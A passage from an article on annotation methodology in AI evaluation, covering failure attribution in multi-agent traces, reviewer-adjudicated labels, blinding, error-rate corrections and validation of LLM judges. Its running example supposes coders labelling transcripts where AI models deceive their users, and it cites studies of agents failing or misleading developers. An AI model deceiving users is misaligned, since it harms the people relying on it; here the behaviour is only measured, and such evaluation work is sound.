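Many tests were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the correction, which can happen even when the diagnosis is right. In one run, the browsing agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of an article but could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive tasks became solvable.

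It can also succeed by luck. If the agents had a 20% chance of succeeding on a rerun without a correction, at least two of three reruns would succeed about 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues do not report uncorrected reruns from the same steps, so it is hard to tell how many of the 27 validated proposals succeeded by chance.

Chen and colleagues use a more limited test. They correct a suspected step and examine only the next three, because they found that a long task often fails even after a good correction. This shows whether the correction improves those three steps, but not whether the original mistake caused the final failure.

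Even a perfect test might not yield a single label. Ma and colleagues found that different corrections could each repair the same failed task. In such cases, an experiment can identify the decisive steps, but choosing the earliest one is still a convention.

### Keeping every expert's labels

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the search for a single answer to what caused a failure. Its dataset, MP-Bench, has 289 traces from the same two kinds of agent team as Who&When. Three experts, working separately, labelled every trace, which took about 346 hours. They marked each incorrect step, explained what was wrong and described what the agent should have done. The researchers then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them.

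Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Based on these shares, when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it about 48% of the time.

In and colleagues don't report a chance-corrected coefficient, and their percentages leave out the steps nobody marked. The percentages still imply that Fleiss' kappa could not exceed 0.48, however rare the marks were. It would be about 0.29 if half of all steps had at least one mark and 0.41 if a fifth did. These values are not directly comparable with Chen's 0.64, because finding every mistake in a trace is a different task from choosing the decisive one.

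They argue for keeping all the labels because a task can often be done in more than one way. Suppose an agent writes code to answer a question without first searching the web. An expert who expects a search will mark this step as a failure, while another may consider the code a reasonable start. If a benchmark keeps only the first expert's label, it penalises a model that reasons like the second. The number of experts who marked a problem also helps developers decide what to fix first, because a problem that all three found is more likely to be worth fixing than one that only one found.

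A count out of three is a rough guide, however. If half of all qualified experts would mark a particular step, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly one of three would.

### Telling ambiguity from error

A step can have only one mark without being truly ambiguous, so the 56.1% doesn't measure how many steps are ambiguous. The other two experts may have overlooked the mistake, or one expert may have had a lower threshold for calling something incorrect. The instructions also asked the experts to mark every repetition of a failure. If an agent scrolls uselessly five times, and one expert marks all five steps while the others mark only the first, that single difference in thoroughness produces four steps with one mark each.

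The written reasons help when experts criticise the same step on different grounds, but experts gave no reason for leaving a step unmarked. If each expert could see the others' marks and privately revise their own, the changes would help separate oversights from real differences over strategy.

Some disagreements may come from missing evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that the Who&When traces record what each agent produced but not everything it received. They estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 traces, or about 39, developers can't reliably assign blame from such a record. In one example, they reran the system to recover the missing inputs, and the decisive step became much clearer. Two experts who disagree about a trace with missing inputs may both be guessing. Keeping both labels would record their uncertainty, but logs that include the inputs would be more useful.

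Whether a trace has one right answer therefore depends on the trace and on the rule. The trace whose label didn't account for a content-filter error probably has a right answer that the experts missed. The verifier example has one right answer under each definition, but the two answers differ. The NASA task may have several, since its attempts failed for different reasons. Consensus gives each trace a single agreed label, so later users can't tell these cases apart. Keeping the original labels preserves the disagreement, but someone still has to work out what caused it.

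### What the scores can support

Zhang and colleagues report best scores of 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. These come from different methods, both using GPT-4o. "All at once" gives the model the whole trace. "Step by step" reveals one step at a time and stops when the model reports an error. "Binary search" repeatedly asks which half of the trace contains the mistake. The table averages their results over both types of agent team, with and without the task's correct answer:

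| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

If the consensus labels are right for nearly every trace, these figures measure how well the methods locate failures. If some labels are wrong, a correct prediction can count as an error. If several answers are defensible, the figures measure how often the model made the same choice as one group of experts.

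The step score is more vulnerable to these problems than the agent score. Two experts can blame the same agent and still choose different steps, and Chen's alphas were higher for agents than for steps. Counting near misses as correct helps only partly. On the Magentic-One traces, the "all at once" method found the exact step about 4% of the time and came within five steps 43% of the time. But in the NASA task, the scrolling error and the confusion over the calendar are more than 20 steps apart, too far for a five-step allowance to cover.

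The prompt, as well as doubtful labels, contributed to the low scores. Ma and colleagues noticed that the model often named a step beyond the end of the trace, so they numbered the steps in the prompt. With the same labels, and with the whole trace and the task's correct answer supplied, GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One traces and from 15% to 40% on those from automatically assembled teams. In the same 2025 experiments, GPT-5 also received the experts' guide and reached 24% and 46% for steps, and 59% and 62% for agents, on the same two sets of traces.

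In and colleagues go further and attribute the earlier poor results to assuming a single answer rather than to the models. On MP-Bench, several models ranked the faulty steps much better than chance. But the researchers also used newer models, sampled each one three times, and gave credit for finding any step an expert had marked. To isolate the effect of the labels, they would have to score the same predictions on the same traces twice, once against a single agreed step and once against all three experts' marks.

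Ma's review suggests that both explanations are partly right. Even on the 15 traces with accepted labels, GPT-4o and GPT-5 missed the labelled step about half the time. If Chen's experts did agree on the step in about two-thirds of traces, 14.2% is also far below what people achieve, although those experts had fuller records. The equivalent human figure for Who&When is unknown, because no second expert labelled the full set of traces without seeing the first expert's answers.

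## Failed web tasks: one reviewer decides the final label

A study can have one person decide the final labels instead of asking coders to reach consensus. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for SymFail, a dataset of 536 failed traces. Three coders labelled every trace separately, then a fourth read each trace alongside their labels and decided the final label. The paper reports both the agreement among the first three and how often the fourth disagreed with them, which few studies do.

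### Three coders and a reviewer

The traces come from 200 web tasks, such as retrieving information from a site or changing its content. Luan and colleagues ran each task once on each of three multi-agent systems, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They needed to know what had gone wrong in each failed run, and where, so they could test ways of repairing the failures.

They condensed Cemri and colleagues' failure types into four categories. A constraint violation means the agent breaks an explicit requirement of the task. Stalled progress means it repeats itself without getting closer to the goal. An unresolved condition is a problem the agent leaves unsolved, such as an error or an inaccessible page. An inconsistency is a mismatch between what the agent planned or claimed and what happened.

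Each label has four parts: every category that applies, the main category, the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the failure, and the type of that step (an agent's action, a tool call, a tool's result or the final answer). The reviewer saw the coders' labels, reasons and evidence, and could change any part of the label, whatever the majority had chosen.

Among the three coders, Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the main category and 0.81 for the type of step. All three chose the same step in 396 traces (74%). Kappa for whether a category applied at all ranged from 0.37 for stalled progress to 0.72 for an unresolved condition. All three gave the same complete label to only 210 traces.

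### How far the final labels moved

The reviewer often chose something other than the majority's label:

| Complete labels from the three coders | Traces | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| All three identical | 210 | Kept in 187, changed in 23 |
| Two identical | 214 | The majority's in 124, the third coder's in 48, a new one in 42 |
| All different | 112 | One of the three in 77, a new one in 35 |

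The final label matched the labels of all three coders in 187 traces, two coders in 124, one in 125 and none in 100. Those 100 labels count as new even if only one of their four parts is new, so the reviewer did not reject everything the coders had said about those traces. But where two coders gave identical labels and the third differed, the reviewer overruled the two in 90 of 214 traces (42%).

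The changes to the categories are easier to interpret. In 423 traces, the final categories were all those that at least one coder had proposed. In the other 113, the reviewer added 123 category assignments that no coder had made and removed 69 of the coders' assignments, including 16 constraint violations that all three coders had marked.

Of the 123 additions, 86 were for stalled progress, the category with the lowest kappa. It was marked in 288 traces (54%) in the final labels. We can calculate from the coders' kappa and raw agreement that a single coder marked it in about 21% of traces on average, and that at most 42% of traces had a mark from any of the three. A reader who sees only the final labels would not know that the original coders probably each found stalling in far fewer traces.

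The reviewer may have been right. Stalled progress is hard to judge because one sensible retry doesn't count, and the coder has to decide when it is clear from the trace that the current plan cannot work. Luan and colleagues say they spelled out this rule because agreement was low, so the coders may not have had it in its final form. But the rule mostly narrows the category, so it is unlikely to explain the 86 additions.

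The SymFail reviewer could catch errors that all the coders shared, which the retina specialists could not do because they discussed only contested photographs. The 16 removed constraint violations may be such errors, but nobody checked the reviewer's decisions in the same way.

### What the kappa of 0.62 covers

The 0.62 measures how consistently three trained coders chose a main category when they worked separately. Luan and colleagues rightly left the final labels out of the calculation, because the reviewer had seen the coders' answers.

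The reliability of the final labels is therefore unknown. They could be more repeatable than the coders' own labels, since the reviewer had three opinions and their evidence to work from, or less repeatable if another reviewer would have made different changes. A second reviewer could test this by choosing final labels for the same traces from the same three sets of labels, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Repeating the process with a new team of three coders and a reviewer would be a stricter test, like the comparison of separate pairs in medicine.

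The kappa of 0.62 is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. On average, two coders chose the same main category in 89.9% of traces. With agreement that high, kappa is 0.62 only if chance agreement is about 0.73, which would require about 85% of the coders' choices to fall in one category. But the largest category in the final labels has only 38% of the traces.

The reviewer's changes can't explain the difference. At least 333 traces ended in a category other than the coders' dominant one, and in at least 233 of those a coder had proposed the complete final label, including its main category. The coders split over the main category in only 77 traces, so all three must have agreed on a category other than the dominant one in at least 156. Those 156 traces account for 468 of the 1,608 choices, or 29%, but a kappa of 0.62 allows only about 16% of choices to fall outside the dominant category.

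At least one of the published figures must be wrong or was calculated in a way the researchers do not describe. If the coders' labels were spread across the categories much like the final labels, 89.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.86. Luan and colleagues released the initial labels, so anyone can recalculate kappa.

### A study that reopened only the unresolved cases

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) gave their reviewers a smaller role in *AURA-Eval*. They stopped an agent's log at a risky moment and prompted a language model for the next thought and action. Three labels recorded whether the thought recognised the risk, what type of action the model took, and whether the action was safe.

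Three people from a pool of six separately labelled each output in a validation sample. Of the 243 outputs the researchers kept, 165 received the same label from all three people, 67 received the same label from two of them, and 11 received three different labels. Reviewers then assigned final labels to the unresolved cases, presumably those 11. The researchers stored the final labels separately, so the original labels did not change.

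SymFail also keeps both sets, but nearly every final label in *AURA-Eval* appears to have been chosen independently by at least two people, so its agreement figures apply much more directly to the final labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for safety, 0.73 for the type of action and 0.51 for recognising risk. The overall alpha of 0.74 is less useful because it pools three different sets of labels, which can inflate the coefficient.

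Shang and colleagues also dropped eight of the 251 outputs in the original sample, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. Seven of the eight belonged to the sample for type of action. Average agreement between two coders was 78% on the 77 outputs that remained in that sample. If all three coders had differed on each of the seven, average agreement on the full 84 would have been 72%. Dropping a scenario with no clear request makes sense, but dropping an output because it fits two labels is harder to justify, since it removes the kind of disagreement that the figure should measure.

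### How final labels enter the results

Some of SymFail's results do not depend on the labels. Restarting a failed task from scratch, with up to three attempts, repaired 6.9% of the failures. A method that looked for a suspicious step and intervened there repaired 20.1%. The benchmarks' evaluators decided whether a repair had worked, so the reviewer could not have influenced either figure.

Starting again repaired 12 of the 125 failures whose main category was constraint violation (9.6%) and 3 of the 69 with stalled progress (4.3%). If the reviewer had assigned three of the repaired constraint violations to stalled progress instead, the order would have reversed, with rates of 7.4% and 8.3%. Given how much the reviewer changed the labels for stalled progress, this comparison deserves little weight.

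The deception study has the same problem with its main result. A and B both said "deceived" for 30 of the 200 transcripts and disagreed on another 30. They settled 27 of those by discussion. Suppose a third coder decides the last three, one as "deceived" and two as not, so that 16 of the 30 contested transcripts become "deceived". The rate of deception now depends on the rule:

- 15% (30 of 200) if both coders must say yes;
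- 30% (60 of 200) if one yes is enough;
- 23% (46 of 200) with the resolved labels.

If coders change only the transcripts they disagreed on, the resolved rate for a label must fall between the share of transcripts every coder marked and the share at least one coder marked. SymFail's reviewer could change any label, which is how the final rate for stalled progress reached 54% even though at most 42% of traces had been marked for it by any coder.

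The right rule depends on how the labels will be used. If they decide which transcripts a safety team rereads, one yes may be enough, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of reading. A public statement that an agent deceived its users in a certain share of conversations needs a stricter standard. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

### A ranking that reverses

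Now suppose that the 200 transcripts came from two AI models, X and Y, with 100 each. Both coders said "deceived" for 14 of X's transcripts and 16 of Y's. Each model has 15 contested transcripts. A and B resolve 11 of X's as "deceived" but only 5 of Y's:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders said "deceived" | 14% | 16% |
| At least one said "deceived" | 29% | 31% |
| Resolved labels | 25% | 21% |

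Y looks slightly more deceptive than X whether the researchers count only the agreed cases or every suspected case. With the resolved labels, X looks more deceptive. This reversal comes entirely from how the coders settled 30 transcripts they had initially disagreed about.

A small difference in treatment can reverse the order. Y starts two transcripts ahead, so X overtakes it if the coders settle on "deceived" for three more of X's contested transcripts than of Y's.

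The labels can't distinguish between three explanations for the difference. It could be real, because X may deceive in subtler ways that one coder tends to miss at first and recognises after discussion. It could be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 7% of the time if the coders settled their disagreements without regard to the model. Or the coders may have expected X to be deceptive and read its ambiguous transcripts less charitably.

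With 100 transcripts per model, the 95% interval around X's four-point lead runs from about −8 to 16 points, so a careful researcher wouldn't claim a difference anyway. With 1,000 per model and the same proportions, the interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 7.7 points, and X's lead would look established. A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't remove a bias in how the coders resolve disagreements.

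### Hiding which model produced a transcript

Coders can rule out one of these explanations if they don't know which model produced each transcript, both when they first label the transcripts and when they resolve their disagreements. Coders mostly disagree about transcripts where the evidence is thin or the rule is unclear, and in those cases an expectation about the model can easily change the label. In a discussion, one coder can also pass that expectation on to the other, for example by saying "this is the model that lied about the tests."

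Medical trials provide the best evidence that such knowledge affects judgements. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares trials whose assessors knew which patients received the treatment with trials whose assessors didn't. It uses a ratio that is below 1 if the reported benefits were larger when assessors knew. For yes/no outcomes that require judgement, the ratio was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), but that estimate comes from a single study. Across four studies that mixed such outcomes with objective ones, the combined ratio was 1.01, so there was no sign of bias on average.

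Trials with and without blinding may differ in other ways too, so *The impact of blinding on trial results* also looks at comparisons within the same trial, where such differences matter much less. It concludes, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate the benefit of a treatment. Whether an agent deceived its user is a matter of judgement, so it resembles the outcomes for which blinding made a difference.

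The same precaution applies to language models used as coders. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), several models evaluated texts either with no information about the author or with a statement, sometimes false, that a particular model had written them. Naming an author biased the ratings.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) removed identifying metadata from the models' answers before people rated them. A and B's transcripts would also need random identification numbers and a shuffled order, and someone would have to delete any passage in which a model states its own name. Coders may still recognise a model from its style, so the researchers can ask them to guess which model wrote each transcript. If coders can't tell the models apart and both are equally common, about half the guesses should be right.

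If a third person settles the disagreements, the researchers should also hide who assigned each label. Otherwise that person may side with the more senior coder. *Peerify* (2026) is a good example. Two language models separately labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a human arbitrator decided every case on which they differed. The arbitrator saw both labels in random order, without knowing which model had chosen which, and could reject both.

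Blinding cannot correct every bias. If X writes long, hedged answers and the coders consider hedging evasive, they will judge X more harshly even if they don't know which model it is.

### Observed rates and true rates

Epidemiologists have long used a formula for how labelling errors affect a rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated judges, but it holds for any yes/no label. Let θ be the true rate of deception and p the rate in the labels. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of deceptive transcripts that the coders label "deceived". Specificity (Sp) is the share of honest ones that they label "did not deceive". Then

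p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The first term counts the deceptive transcripts that the coders found, and the second their false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The resolved rate in the deception study is 0.23. The true rate behind it could be very different:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 90% | 95% | 21% |
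| 75% | 98% | 29% |
| 95% | 85% | 10% |

Specificity matters so much because most transcripts are honest. If 20 of 200 are deceptive, a 15% false-alarm rate among the other 180 produces 27 false accusations, more than the 20 real cases.

A and B can't work out which row applies to them from their own labels. To calculate sensitivity, they would need to know which transcripts are truly deceptive, and the resolved labels are their best estimate of that. Comparing the resolved labels with themselves would give 100% for both sensitivity and specificity. The error rates calculated earlier for each coder don't help either, because they describe the labels before discussion and don't separate false alarms from misses.

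The researchers need an outside check. For example, they could secretly instruct an agent to mislead its user in 40 conversations, mix these with the other transcripts, and have A and B label and resolve them all in the usual way. If 34 of the 40 end up labeled "deceived", the estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. The researchers could estimate specificity from conversations in which the agent had no opportunity to deceive. However, deception on instruction may be cruder than the kind the study is about, and so easier to notice.

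Lee and colleagues assume that human coders do not disagree or have already resolved their disagreements, and they treat the resulting labels as correct. Their correction can therefore adjust an automated judge's rate to match the human labels, but it does not remove any errors in those labels.

The formula also explains when errors can reverse a ranking. If the coders have the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, subtracting one model's rate from the other's gives

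pX − pY = (Se + Sp − 1) × (θX − θY)

If coders have the same error rates in both groups being compared, their errors make the difference between the groups look smaller but can't change its direction, as long as the coders do better than chance. At 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the observed difference is 80% of the true one.

Unequal error rates can create a gap between models that deceive equally often. Suppose X and Y both deceive in 20% of transcripts, and the coders catch 85% of those cases for each model. If the coders' specificity is 90% for X and 95% for Y, the expected rates are the 25% and 21% in the example. Four extra false alarms among X's 80 honest transcripts account for the entire gap. Blinding is meant to keep the error rates for the two models as similar as possible, even if nobody knows what they are.

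*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real data. Fiedler used an automated judge to compare the accuracy of two language models on exam-style questions. To correct for the judge's mistakes, he applied the same error rates to both models, although the judge assessed one much more accurately than the other. In one of the two main subjects, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. This kind of correction is safe only if someone has checked the judge's error rates for each model separately.

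### The sensitivity analysis

Without an outside check, researchers can still find out whether a result depends on how the coders resolved their disagreements. They repeat the calculation with each coder's independent labels, under both extreme rules, and without the contested items. (This is called a sensitivity analysis, which has nothing to do with the sensitivity in the formula.)

Suppose that coder A had said "deceived" for 10 of each model's 15 contested transcripts and coder B for the other 5:

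| Labels used | X | Y | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A alone | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| Coder B alone | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Both said "deceived" | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| At least one said "deceived" | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Contested transcripts left out | 16.5% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Resolved labels | 25% | 21% | 23% |

The overall rate varies by a factor of two, so the study can claim little more than that the agents deceived users in between 15% and 30% of transcripts. X ranks above Y only in the last row, so the researchers should report that the ranking depends on how disagreements are resolved, and recheck the 16 contested transcripts that became "deceived".

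Leaving out the contested transcripts gives a rate of 17.6%, but only among the transcripts that were clear to both coders. If subtle deception is more likely to be contested, this figure will be too low, and a model that deceives subtly will benefit most. *AURA-Eval* leaves outputs out of its headline rates if its three automated judges don't reach a majority. The safety label has only two options, so the judges always reach a majority on it if they all answer. The other two labels have four and six options, so the exclusion can affect them.

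The first five rows treat both models alike, so they can't show how much the comparison could shift if the models were treated differently. To find that out, the researchers need to combine the extremes. If every contested transcript counts against X and none against Y, X leads by 13 points (29% to 16%). In the opposite case, Y leads by 17 (31% to 14%). This range is usually too wide to settle the ranking, but it is the only one that holds whatever bias affected the discussion. If the same model leads in both cases, no way of resolving the contested items could reverse the ranking.

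If a reviewer can also change labels on which the coders agreed, as in SymFail, the final figure may lie outside every range based on the independent labels. It then helps to report the coders' own rates for comparison. For stalled progress, a table would show about 21% for the average coder and 54% after review, so readers would see that the difference needs explaining.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, ran this kind of check on 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six language models. Two paid crowd workers and two experts had judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so the rule for settling a split decided a large share of the labels. Jha tried four such rules, and also tried keeping only the comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. Experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of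 comparisons, depending on the method. The two groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the models under four of the five methods. Under the other method, four of the six models changed places.

The ranking stayed the same in large part because there were few models and clear gaps between them. Jha estimates that switching from one group's labels to the other's would change at least one model's rank in 28% of cases with six models and 86% with ten. So even if a sensitivity analysis leaves one ranking unchanged, the order could still change in a longer list of closely matched models.

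*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports one of its comparisons using both a benchmark's original labels and corrected ones, a practice other studies could copy. An automated judge called JEV was 14.6 points less accurate than GPT-6 on the original labels, and 16.0 points less accurate (95% interval 12.3 to 20.0) after people examined the disputed items and corrected the labels. The paper describes the corrected accuracy as a sensitivity analysis rather than a replacement for the original. GPT-6 is ahead either way, so a reader who distrusts the corrections can still accept the conclusion.

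## Automated judges scored against resolved human labels

Researchers often use resolved labels to check an automated judge. People label a small sample and settle their disagreements, and the researchers compare a language model's labels with the resolved ones. If the match is good enough, the model labels the rest of the data. Its score on the sample may then be the only evidence for the quality of thousands of labels. Papers often report this score beside the agreement between the human coders, and that comparison makes the judge look better than it is.

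### A judge for 16,118 coding episodes

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when developers work with AI coding agents in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used GPT-5.4 to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work from the logs of 20,574 real sessions. The same model then acted as the judge and labelled every episode on six questions, such as what went wrong, why, and how severe the damage was.

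To check the judge, two of the researchers separately labelled a random sample of 100 episodes. Their labels matched exactly 78% of the time. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion, and the judge matched the resolved labels 82% of the time. Both figures are plain averages over the six questions.

Two of the questions applied to few episodes in the sample. Only nine had damage to locate, and 14 had a visible resolution that could be credited to someone. The researchers added 20 episodes for each question. The coders' agreement on who had resolved the problem is 93% in the paper's appendix, which fits 13 of the first 14 episodes, but 85% in the main table, which fits 29 of all 34.

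The 78% measures agreement between two individual coders, each with their own slips and habits, while the 82% measures the judge's agreement with an answer that two people had already argued over. The figures therefore don't show that the judge is more accurate than the people, and Tang and colleagues do not claim this. To compare the judge with a person, we would also need to know how often each coder matched that answer.

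### How often a coder matches the resolved labels

Let d be the share of items that two coders contest. Suppose that the labels they agreed on stand, and that each contested item takes the label of one coder or the other. Both coders then match the resolved labels on all the uncontested items, a share of 1 − d. If coder A's label prevails on a share w of the contested items,

A's match = 1 − d + wd

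B's match = 1 − d + (1 − w)d

The average of the two is 1 − d/2. Because w cancels out, the average is the same whether one coder won every argument or each won half.

In the coding-agent study, d is 0.22, so the average coder would match the resolved labels 89% of the time. The judge matched them 82% of the time, which is seven percentage points lower.

In the deception study, suppose that A's label prevailed on 20 of the 30 contested transcripts and B's on 10. A then matches the resolved labels on 190 of 200 transcripts (95%) and B on 180 (90%), for an average of 92.5%, or 1 − 0.15/2. A judge that matches them on 176 (88%) does worse than both coders, even though 88% is higher than the coders' 85% agreement with each other. Kappa is also higher against the resolved labels. It is 0.57 between A and B, but 0.86 between A and the resolved labels and 0.70 between B and the resolved labels.

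With more than two possible labels, a discussion can also end with one that neither coder had chosen. If this happens on a share n of all items, the coders' average match falls to 1 − (d + n)/2. At worst n equals d, and the average is no higher than the coders' original agreement. This gives a range for most of the questions in the coding-agent study:

| Question | Coders' agreement | Coders' average match with resolved labels | Judge's match |
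|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | 79% | 79% to 89.5% | 84% |
| Why it went wrong | 65% | 65% to 82.5% | 72% |
| Severity of the damage | 71% | 71% to 85.5% | 64% |
| Location of the damage | 76% | 76% to 88% | 86% |
| Whether the log shows a resolution | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Who resolved the problem | 85% | 85% to 92.5% | 88% |
| **Average** | **78%** | **79% to 89%** | **82%** |

The upper end of each range is usually more realistic. For the judge to equal the coders overall, the coders would have to resolve about 14 of every 22 contested labels to something neither had chosen. New labels are most likely on the first two questions, because an episode can have several causes or symptoms and only an identical set counts as a match. If each coder chose a single, different symptom, they may have settled on both.

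The judge's 64% on severity is below even the coders' agreement with each other, so it did worse than they did however they resolved their differences. The question of whether the log shows a resolution has only two options, so the rule is exact there, and the judge tied with the average coder. But the answer for nearly all episodes is "unknown", and a judge that always gave that answer would have scored almost 90%.

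### Separate tables in a study of refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how 16 language models word their refusals of harmful requests. Two of the authors separately labelled 100 responses and calculated their agreement before adjudicating the disputed cases. One table gives the coders' agreement from the independent round, and another gives the agreement between the judge, GPT-5.5, and the adjudicated labels. Both tables report results for each label and state the number of responses, so a reader can make the comparison between them that the paper omits.

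The next table does this for five of the labels, which the coders applied to the 77 refusals. The middle column uses the 1 − d/2 rule, on the assumption that adjudication did not change labels the coders had agreed on.

| Label | Coders' agreement | Coders' average match with final labels | Judge's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses explicitly | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Offers other help | 96.1% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
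| Condemns the request | 98.7% | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| Gives alternative help | 98.7% | 99.4% | 83.1% |
| Recommends a morally better course | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |

For explicit refusals, the judge missed the final label as often as the average coder did, even though kappa is 0.88 between the judge and the final labels and 0.82 between the coders. The coders disagreed on two responses, so together they missed the final label twice, an average of once each. The judge also missed it once.

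The judge clearly does worse than the coders on the last three labels. The coders may be a demanding comparison, because they had refined the codebook together over three pilot rounds, while the judge had only the written rules and 25 worked examples. A new human coder given the same material might not reach 100% either. The judge's scores may be slightly too high, since Li and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.3 by testing both on these same 100 responses.

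### The judge for multi-agent failures

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model as the judge to label the full dataset of 1,642 traces. The model received each trace with definitions of the failure types and some examples from the human-labelled data. On held-out traces from the rounds in which three coders had worked separately, it reached 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, its accuracy was 89% and its kappa was 0.58.

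The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most failure types are absent from most traces. Together with the published precision (83% of the judge's marks were correct) and recall (the judge found 77% of the human marks), it implies that people marked a failure in about 16% of the possible places. A judge that never marked anything would therefore have been about 84% accurate.

The judge's kappa of 0.77 is lower than the 0.88 that the coders reached with one another in their final rounds. If the judge was scored against the coders' resolved labels, the comparison favours the judge, because the coders would match those labels more closely than they matched one another. The judge therefore probably applied the list less consistently than the trained coders did. The size of the difference is hard to estimate because people labelled only about 20 traces, and some of those supplied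 the examples.

### Coders who helped to set the standard

Comparing a judge's score with the coders' average score of 1 − d/2 is also flawed, because the coders helped make the labels they are scored against. Both are marked correct on every item they agreed on, even if they were wrong, and one of them is marked correct on every yes/no item they disagreed on.

Two coders who labelled at random at A's and B's rates would agree on about 65% of transcripts. After resolving the rest, they would match the resolved labels 82.5% of the time on average. A judge that identified every deception correctly would match those labels only about 65% of the time, so this comparison would rank it below coders who hadn't read the transcripts.

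One solution is to recruit a new coder, C, who labels the 200 transcripts alone, using only the codebook and without joining the discussion. C and the judge are then scored against the same resolved labels, which neither of them influenced. Suppose C matches those labels on 174 transcripts and the judge on 176, and that on 30 transcripts exactly one of them matches. The 95% interval around the judge's one-point lead runs from about −4 to 6 points. The judge would then be roughly as good as another trained person, although a sample of 200 transcripts is too small to rule out a modest difference either way.

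Researchers can also score each coder against a standard that coder didn't help set. With only A and B, this means comparing the judge's labels with each coder's independent labels, and A's with B's. Suppose 158 of the judge's 176 matches are on the 170 uncontested transcripts and the other 18 are on the 30 contested ones. The judge agrees with exactly one coder on every contested transcript, which adds an average of 15 matches per coder, so its average agreement with the two is (158 + 15)/200, or 86.5%. That is slightly higher than the 85% agreement between A and B.

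However, the contested transcripts contribute 15 to that sum no matter how the judge labels them. With two coders and a yes/no label, this comparison tests the judge only on the transcripts where the coders agreed. Testing it on the others requires at least one more coder.

The human agreement figure must also come from the same task as the judge's. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents damage correct work after a false accusation. The judge matched expert labels in 85.0% of audited runs on whether the agent accepted the blame, and in 88.3% on whether it used the available evidence. Two reviewers agreed 93.2% of the time, but they were deciding whether each test task was fit for release, so their agreement doesn't show how well a person would do the judge's task.

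### Tests that leave one coder out

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the idea of leaving a coder out into a statistical test. The test requires at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 items. For each item, the researchers set one coder aside and count how many of the remaining coders agree with the judge and how many agree with the excluded coder. Whichever has more matches gets a point, and both get one if they tie.

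Suppose A, C and the judge label a transcript "deceived", and B labels it "did not deceive". With B set aside, the judge matches both remaining coders and B matches neither, so only the judge gets a point. With A set aside, the judge and A each match C but not B, so both get a point.

If ρ(judge) and ρ(coder) are the shares of items on which each gets a point, the judge beats that coder when the data show, with statistical significance, that

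ρ(judge) > ρ(coder) − ε

The researchers repeat this for every coder, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of a judge, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts it would replace.

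On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six language models tested passed with some form of prompt. A judge's accuracy alone did not determine whether it passed. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a task with 16 possible relations between pairs of words, though it matched the majority label only 39% of the time, while GPT-4o matched it 68% of the time in a comparison of chatbot conversations and failed. Pairs of human coders agreed on 33% of items in the first task and 66% in the second. The second dataset had only about 82 items per coder, so a good judge might have failed for lack of data.

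A later version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), suits datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the judge passes if the data show that it increases disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. For example, if alpha among the people is 0.57, the replacement must keep it above about 0.53.

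Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the judges passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%), though some of this gain may be luck because each judge had five chances. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha among the human coders is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve.

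Both tests measure how well a judge agrees with a group of coders, so they cannot detect a mistake that the whole group makes, and a judge that repeats the mistake will score well. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the coders, and suggest running the test separately for each group of coders when their different perspectives matter.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

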